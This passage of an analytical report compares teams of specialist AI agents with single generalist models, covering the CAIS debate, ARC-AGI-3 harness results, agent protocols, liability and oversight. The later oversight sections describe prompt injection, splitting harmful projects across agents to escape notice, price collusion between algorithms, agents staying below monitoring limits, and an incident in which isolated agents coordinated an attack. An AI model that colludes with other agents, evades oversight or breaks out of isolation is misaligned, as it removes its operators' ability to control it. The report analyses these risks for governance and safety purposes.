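The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) responded to Drexler's 2019 report in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He objected that combining many narrow modules to do well on new tasks is difficult and "will require a broad understanding of the world". If he is right, the system's generality comes from the planner, and the experts only add depth.

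*Orchestrating Intelligence* accepts that the planner's "specialized role" is generality, but argues that this is less demanding than it seems because the planner needs "wisdom about what to ask or request, not encyclopedic knowledge". The battery maker's planner has to know that export controls exist and that a deal with a foreign company can trigger them, but not which technologies require an export license. This knowledge is shallow, but the planner needs similar knowledge of every other field that might matter, and such breadth is a large part of what makes a model a generalist.

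A planner could avoid some of this by sending the task to every expert and asking whether it involves their field. Fifty short replies would take little computation, but 10,000 experts given a 500-word task would process 5 million words in total before starting work. Some experts would wrongly reply that the task involves their field. The method also can't identify a relevant field that no expert covers.

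Rohin Shah, another safety researcher who discussed the report at length, replied to Ngo that a service can have a narrow job and still understand a great deal about the world. Translation is the usual example, since a good translator of technical and historical texts needs to know something about engineering and history. This is a fair defense of Comprehensive AI Services, but it doesn't help the case for domain experts, because a service is defined by its job, whatever it knows. A generalist that only plans is a service, and so is the same generalist prompted to act as a lawyer. Drexler's model could therefore come true with role agents alone. Ngo complained that the notion of a service was fuzzy, and that matters here because the term covers both domain experts and generalists given a role.

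Ngo guessed that Drexler would respond that the planner itself could be built from bounded services. Shah said he would make that argument too, and he and Ngo agreed that the dispute depended on how well the planner's work can be broken into smaller tasks. The trained teams described earlier offer no example of generality arising from narrow parts, because each included at least one generalist. TRINITY's planner was tiny, but generalists such as GPT-5 did the actual planning. ToolOrchestra's planner was itself a small generalist and relied heavily on a large one.

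Developments since 2019 have supported the critics on one point. Drexler wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" what generalization by a single system could mean across the whole range of human knowledge. Large language models soon showed what it could mean, and he later acknowledged that they had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his case that single general agents would be more complex to build. Shah had expected modular systems to come first for any given task, and integrated ones to replace them gradually as computing power and data grew. Programming has roughly followed that course, with general models overtaking the specialized Codex in under two years, but biomedical systems like Biomni, which use hundreds of separate tools, have not.

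### Ideas that fall between fields

Some problems need an idea that a planner would not ask any single expert for. In 1937, Claude Shannon, who had studied both logic and electrical engineering, showed that Boolean algebra, a branch of logic, describes circuits made of electrical switches. Engineers later used this result to design digital computers. A planner with one expert in each field could have received excellent answers from both without ever asking whether logical formulas can describe circuits.

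Ngo used the essay he was writing as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, drawing on much of his background knowledge. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the text. He argued that systems that learn their own internal divisions tend to outperform systems whose divisions people have specified, because people don't know which divisions are best. He did not object to modules as such.

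Proponents could reply that experts can consult one another directly, as Belova and colleagues suggest. A developer could also train models for pairs of neighboring fields. Fifty fields form only 1,225 pairs in total, though the developer would have to guess which ones will be fruitful. Human specialists also make discoveries across fields by working together, but a human chemist has had a general education and can follow a lawyer's explanation. Most specialist models have something similar, because they start as generalists and keep much of their general knowledge. This makes it more plausible that a team of them could find an idea that draws on two fields, but the result would then be due to their general training.

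### Learning that carries over

Training on one subject can improve a network's performance on another, and this benefit is lost when each subject has its own model. Drexler notes that translation systems had begun to represent meaning independently of any one language. In 2016, Google trained a single network to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. It could then translate between Japanese and Korean, though its training data included no examples of that pair. Two separate networks could have done this only by translating through English. But languages express many of the same ideas, so the benefit is probably much weaker between chemistry and contract law.

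Quirke and colleagues argue the opposite, that subjects sharing a network interfere with one another. They write that fixing a general model in one domain often makes it worse in others, whereas a developer can improve one specialist without affecting the others. The work they cite is largely about catastrophic forgetting, which is a real problem when patching a model. But developers reduce it by mixing subjects in training, and the translation result shows that the mixture can help.

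The tests of specialists described earlier gave mixed results. The general Llama model beat its physics and chemistry counterparts in their own fields, whereas the specialists in *SEAgent* lost only to a generalist that had learned from them. Ngo argued that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, and that if many services need the same faculties, it is wasteful to build them separately for each one. Fine-tuning experts from one shared base model partly answers this, since they inherit any transfer that happened before they were separated, but anything the chemist model learns afterwards doesn't reach the lawyer model's weights.

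### How a single generalist does on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known recent test of how AI handles unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games require no expertise, only basic knowledge such as what an object is, so nobody can prepare by studying a subject. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that people can solve all the games. The organization tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need.

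ARC Prize ran OpenAI's generalist GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the history when the conversation grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
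|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7 percent in the Standard harness to 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, using the same weights. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On runs that succeeded in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens. At maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels.

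An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compression roughly tripled Sol's scores. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The model matters too, since the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent in that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

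The gap between the harnesses suggests that a team of models may do worse when one hands work to another. In the Standard harness, an agent in effect passes notes to its own later steps, and it does far worse than when it keeps its full reasoning. A worker that receives a planner's summary is in a similar position, with the added disadvantage that it didn't write the notes. The comparison is loose, since a planner may know better what a worker needs than a player knows what will matter ten moves later. It also suggests that leaving information out is especially harmful in unfamiliar tasks, because nobody knows yet which observations are important.

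None of this is evidence that specialists help. The weights did not change, Astra had no expert models to call, and better memory would presumably help both a team of experts and a single generalist. A third harness, PRO-LONG, came closer to making experts on demand. Astra used it to write and run its own software for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. These tools were specialized for a task nobody had described to Astra, but they were ordinary programs written by a single generalist model without domain training.

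ARC-AGI-3 can't show that specialists are useless either, because its games leave out the expert knowledge they would contribute. ARC Prize also says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals that real work often lacks. A test of the proposal would need tasks that are both unfamiliar and technical, such as diagnosing a fault in a new kind of battery from raw laboratory measurements. It would have to compare a generalist working alone with the same generalist directing domain experts, with the same memory in both cases.

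## From single models to networks of agents from many suppliers

Developers now divide work among agents in two ways. In the first, an AI company's own model plans the work and calls copies of itself or smaller related models. In the second, the agents come from different suppliers and may belong to different organizations. A team of domain-expert models would probably need the second arrangement, because one company is unlikely to have the data and staff to train good models for cardiology, patent law and battery chemistry.

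### Products from 2026

The coding tools Claude Code and Codex take the first approach, assigning roles to generalist sub-agents. Moonshot's swarm, which consists of copies of one model, does too. A company that supplies every part can train the planner and the workers together and doesn't have to agree on a message format with anyone else.

According to IBM, the sub-agents in Perplexity Computer run in the cloud and connect only to approved outside services. IBM calls them specialized because of the jobs they do, which does not show that they were trained in particular domains. IBM engineer Aaron Baughman warned that such products tend to overpromise, and Perplexity advertises "fully autonomous project management".

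Microsoft's Researcher, an agent in M365 Copilot, combines models from two suppliers. TechRadar's *When intelligence and trust move together, AI stops being an experiment* explains that an OpenAI GPT model drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it for accuracy, completeness and quality. In Microsoft's own test on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports, the pair scored 57.4 percent, 13.8 percent higher than single-model systems. If that is a relative difference, the best of those systems scored about 50 percent. Microsoft's comparison left out newer single models such as GPT-5.4. It also doesn't show how much Claude contributed, because a second GPT model might have improved the draft too. However, Lu and colleagues found that models gain most from checking answers by a model from another family.

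Both of Researcher's models are generalists. Microsoft also chooses and connects them, so a customer still deals with one company, as with Sakana's Fugu.

FoldRun, an agent for predicting protein structures, uses specialist models. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* describes how another agent can send it a protein sequence. FoldRun then chooses among AlphaFold 2, OpenFold 3 and Boltz-2 depending on the molecule, and adjusts the settings based on the prediction's confidence. These are protein models rather than language models, so FoldRun is closer to a scientific tool with an agent in front of it than to a domain-expert language model.

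### How agents reach tools and each other

Agents from different suppliers need common rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A program called an MCP server lists the tools it offers, and any compatible agent can call them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects one agent to another.

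Suppose the battery maker's planner wants to consult a law firm's patent agent:

1. The planner reads the law firm's agent card, a file that lists what the agent can do, what input it accepts and where to reach it.
2. The planner creates a task, such as deciding whether a product with 1.5 percent of the additive would infringe the patent.
3. The patent agent uses MCP to search a patent database.
4. It sends status updates through A2A while it works, and then the answer.

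The law firm's agent shares only what the task requires. Its memory, tools and reasoning stay private, which protects the firm's methods but makes its answer harder to check.

MCP appears to be much more widely used. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development software by February 2026 and more than 10,000 published servers. For A2A, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted over 150 supporting organizations in April, up from about 50 a year earlier. These organizations may not use A2A regularly, and the foundation has a reason to promote the project because it hosts it. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A.

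Many companies are not ready for agents that delegate tasks to other agents. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data says that users are still building agents for single tasks, such as collecting documents. His firm uses MCP heavily but A2A very little. Even a company that uses A2A may use it only for its own agents. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon describes using A2A to connect three parts of the company's own assistant after they had to be split into separate programs.

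Common standards also change. Version 1.0 of A2A changed its message format, so the status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. Software that expects the old word has to be rewritten. A neutral owner at least keeps one supplier from making such changes for its own benefit. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* announced in August 2026 that the project was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP.

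### Identity, permission, payment and reputation

In an open network, the battery maker has to do more than exchange messages with the patent agent. It also has to know who runs the agent, limit which files it can read, pay it and judge whether it is reliable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) assesses how well the main standards meet these needs. The table combines that assessment with later changes to A2A.

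| Need | What the standards offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A2A's signed agent cards | Proof that the agent can do what its card claims |
| Permission | MCP gives access to a tool | Built-in limits on how the agent may use the tool |
| Payment | Signed authorizations to spend up to a set amount | A way to hold payment until someone has checked the work |
| Reputation | Nothing in MCP | A shared record of past work |
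| Proof of completion | A2A lets an agent mark a task as completed | A standard place to attach evidence |

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides the authorizations to spend and records who approved a payment. AP2 limits how much the battery maker can lose to a bad worker, but provides no way to get the money back.

Tomašev and colleagues propose managing permissions with digital tokens that carry their own restrictions. The battery maker could give the law firm's agent a token for read-only access to one folder of test results. If that agent hired a translation agent, it could narrow the token's access to a single document but could not widen it. These restrictions would also limit the damage if someone tricked an agent into misusing its access.

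Reputation is harder to build because agents can choose easy work. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones. If nine-tenths of its tasks are easy, its overall success rate is about 95 percent, which is a poor guide for a customer with a hard task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed certificates for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. A certificate's value then depends on whether its issuer could judge the work.

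Eon's engineer also found that A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person who asked the question, or enough information about sources for someone else to check the answer. The missing identity matters because an agent should not reveal salary records to an employee who has no right to see them, even if the request comes through a trusted planner. Eon would choose A2A again, so its engineers evidently consider these gaps manageable within one company. The gaps are more serious between companies that don't share a staff directory or access rules.

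A message standard cannot make the contents of a message safe. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. Gabe Goodhart, another IBM engineer, told IBM that he did not think any of these systems was tackling the problem on the open web. He added that an agent with permission to delete files can make the wrong decision wherever it runs. The standards also do not prevent the handover failures described earlier, because a correctly formatted task can still omit the approval rule that the worker needed.

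### How interchangeable the models are

If agents communicate through common standards, a company should be able to replace one supplier's model with another's. A survey from October 2026 suggests that this is often difficult. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports answers from people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. About 47 percent said that their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous year while keeping the surrounding application. Their experiences were as follows:

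| Result of replacing the model | Share of those who had done so |
|---|---|
| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month | 36% |
| Took almost no effort | 13% |
| New model performed as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

When a new model replaces an old one, it often responds differently to the same messages. Engineers write prompts, tools and tests around the behavior of one model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. Box now tests models and harnesses together.

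These figures are for whole applications, and replacing one narrow worker in a team might take less time. A planner can also adapt to some changes, as the ToolOrchestra planner did when it received unfamiliar workers. But if a team had 50 specialists that each needed one update a year, and each update took an engineer three weeks, the team would need 150 weeks of work a year, or about three full-time engineers.

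Fine-tuned specialists take extra work to build and maintain. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent, which improved its accuracy but not enough. The company later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it needed a specialist team and had to repeat the work for each new model. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, still finds tuned models worthwhile for repeated tasks such as matching freelancers to jobs, but sends open-ended work to larger models. These examples support using small specialists for stable, frequent tasks more than they support maintaining a large collection of experts.

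Switching models takes work, which can make a company dependent on a supplier even when cheaper models are available. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, priced 20 percent below the previous version. A company that spent $20,000 a month on the old version would save $4,000 a month by switching. If the switch took an engineer a month and cost $15,000, the company would need almost four months to recover that cost, and by then another model might be ahead.

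A network of many suppliers reduces this dependence only if the company has already tested a replacement. The network may also have fewer independent suppliers than it seems to. If 20 companies sell expert agents but all build them on the same two general models, a fault in one model could affect half the agents at once. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk "cognitive monoculture". Quirke and colleagues, who expect expert teams to spread power more widely, acknowledge the objection that a few companies could still control the specialist market, particularly if they also control the planners.

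### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

A network of agents might become generally capable without anyone setting out to build a general agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility "patchwork AGI". They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argue that it may first appear in a group of agents, none of which meets that definition alone.

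Their argument starts from the uneven abilities of current agents. One agent may be good at searching, another at extracting figures from documents and a third at writing analysis code. A planner could combine them to produce a financial report that none could produce alone. Businesses would have a reason to build specialized agents because the best general model costs too much for many routine tasks. As standards made it cheaper to connect agents, the network would gain skills and ways to combine them.

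Tomašev and colleagues think general capability could emerge gradually or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better planner. It might emerge without a central planner if agents could find and hire one another. Digital agents have some advantages over human organizations, since they can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can contact every worker directly. But high costs of installing and connecting agents could delay this, much as companies took time to reorganize around electricity and computers.

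The hypothesis doesn't depend on domain-trained models. The agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools, and Tomašev and colleagues say members of a network may be copies of one base model. A patchwork of role agents would therefore meet their definition.

The paper's premises have also weakened since 2025. It cites research in which most models could only manage software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. METR, which did that research, has since estimated that one general model, Claude Mythos Preview, can manage tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours. If single models keep improving this quickly, one of them may become general before a network does. Cheap general models also weaken the argument that cost will push businesses toward specialists.

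A patchwork AGI could be hard to recognize because no company would release it on a particular day. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that groups complete and look for sets of agents that repeatedly work together.

A group of agents can easily pass the first part of that test by combining their permissions more than their intelligence. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent and an insurer's agent could together arrange an appointment that the insurance covers, even if neither could do so alone because it lacks access to the other's records. A stricter test would compare the group with a single generalist that had all the group's tools and data. Breadth is harder to establish, especially when humans help. Tomašev and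 colleagues would still count, in a weaker sense, a network that hires people for narrow or physical tasks, provided that the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

The hypothesis is a reason to monitor networks as well as individual models, but it does not show what networks can do. The controlled comparisons described earlier showed large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

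### Who is responsible when a task changes hands

Suppose the battery maker's agent hires a law firm's patent agent, which hires a translation agent to read a Japanese patent. The translation agent mistranslates "2 percent or above" as "above 2 percent". The battery maker sells a product with exactly 2 percent of the additive and loses a lawsuit. The battery maker never chose the translation agent and may not have known it was involved.

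Tomašev and colleagues, in their paper on delegation, argue that responsibility should follow the chain of contracts. The battery maker would make its claim against the law firm, which could not avoid liability by blaming the translation company but could then seek compensation from it. Since software can't pay damages, this works only if each agent has an identifiable owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes linking every agent's digital identity to a verified legal owner.

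Checking would follow the same chain. The law firm's agent checks the translation, signs a statement of the result and sends it to the battery maker with its own answer. The battery maker then checks the legal work and whether the law firm checked the translation. It doesn't have to inspect the translation agent, which the law firm may want to keep secret for business reasons. But a signed statement proves only that the law firm's agent claims to have checked. If that agent can't read Japanese, its signature is little evidence that the translation is correct, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify its methods.

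They also want planners to decide how to check each subtask before assigning it. If checking a subtask would be too subjective or take too many resources, the planner should divide it further until each piece can be tested. This works well for programming, where a worker can return code with the results of agreed tests. It works less well for the battery decision. The planner can test the additive at 1.5 percent and have someone verify the translation, but dividing the task further won't produce a test of whether buying the license is wise.

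In a long chain, each agent may follow an instruction that looks acceptable while the result drifts away from what the user wanted. For this problem, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain
- stop and ask a person for new authority

They recommend stricter controls for actions that nobody can undo. An agent might draft an email freely but need approval to send it.

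Each choice has a drawback. A company that accepts responsibility for unknown subcontractors will charge for the risk or refuse the work. A person who is asked too often starts approving requests automatically, much as people start ignoring alarms that are usually false. That person may also become a "moral crumple zone", a term Tomašev and colleagues borrow for someone who takes the blame despite having little real control. These procedures may not be worthwhile for small, low-risk tasks, which the paper suggests agents do directly.

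Developers have yet to show that these proposals work at scale. *AESP* (2026), which designs a payment system for agents, describes the framework as conceptual and tries to turn each of its requirements into a technical component. In TechTarget's article, Julie Linn Teigland of the professional services firm EY asks whether companies that have transparency also have control. When a salesperson updates a customer record, for example, agents in sales, finance and human resources may all react, and the company has to decide which takes priority.

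### Whether division makes systems easier to oversee

Supporters of expert teams often present easier oversight as a separate benefit. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler argues that developers can isolate, monitor and constrain a dangerous capability if it sits in its own component. They could also remove certain knowledge from the planner's training data and let the planner consult experts only when necessary. He thinks controlling the information that passes between models is easier than preventing deception by a single large model.

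Quirke and colleagues make a similar case. One model could write a plan, a supervisor model could review it, and others could carry out the steps. The operator can then look for problems wherever one model passes work to another, and can replace a model it doesn't trust. No model controls the whole task. Niranjan Balasubramanian of Stony Brook University told IBM that separate roles also make it easier to find the cause of an error.

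Most of these benefits don't require domain specialists. A company can give two copies of a generalist model different permissions and record every message between them. Removing knowledge from the planner requires different training, but it conflicts with the planner's job. A planner that knows nothing about dangerous chemicals is less likely to misuse them, but also less likely to notice when a chemistry model proposes one.

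Limiting what each worker sees can also help someone with bad intentions, who could divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless and send them to different agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that the purpose may become visible only when someone combines the results. A single model that handled the whole project would have a better chance of recognizing that purpose.

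Some failures arise between agents even if each one works as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and includes a case study of pricing algorithms at German gas stations. *Distributional AGI Safety* explains that algorithms can collude in this way without communicating, because those that track one another's prices can learn to keep them high. An inspector who examined one algorithm would see that it sets prices in response to the market, but would find no agreement to raise them. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, apparently generalists rather than domain specialists, coordinated an attack on another company's systems although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

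Overseers therefore have to watch interactions as well as agents, and the difficulty depends on how the agents connect. If 1,000 workers communicate only through one planner, there are 1,000 connections. If any worker can contact any other, there are 499,500 possible connections. The central planner is easier to monitor but also a single point of failure. Drexler acknowledges that a model specialized in planning could direct enormous resources with few capabilities of its own, so a test of that model alone would understate what it could do.

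Tomašev and colleagues agree that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its interactions happen outside any one model, but they don't expect this to happen automatically. They propose controlled markets with verified owners and limited permissions for agents, and automatic brakes that slow activity when transactions suddenly increase. Agents could learn to stay just below the limits, so overseers would have to keep some limits secret. The number of interactions could also overwhelm human reviewers, and safer agents might lose business to cheaper ones that skip the checks.

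Who owns the parts of a system probably affects oversight more than how many parts there are. A company that runs the whole team can read every instruction and tool call and stop any worker, so dividing a system within one company can make it easier to oversee. In a network of many suppliers, each may treat its model, prompts and subcontractors as trade secrets, so a customer sees only the request and the answer. This can make oversight harder unless the suppliers' contracts and standards require them to share records.

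Drexler's argument also depends on people being able to read the messages between the parts. But he expects models to eventually switch from text to internal representations, which people can't read.
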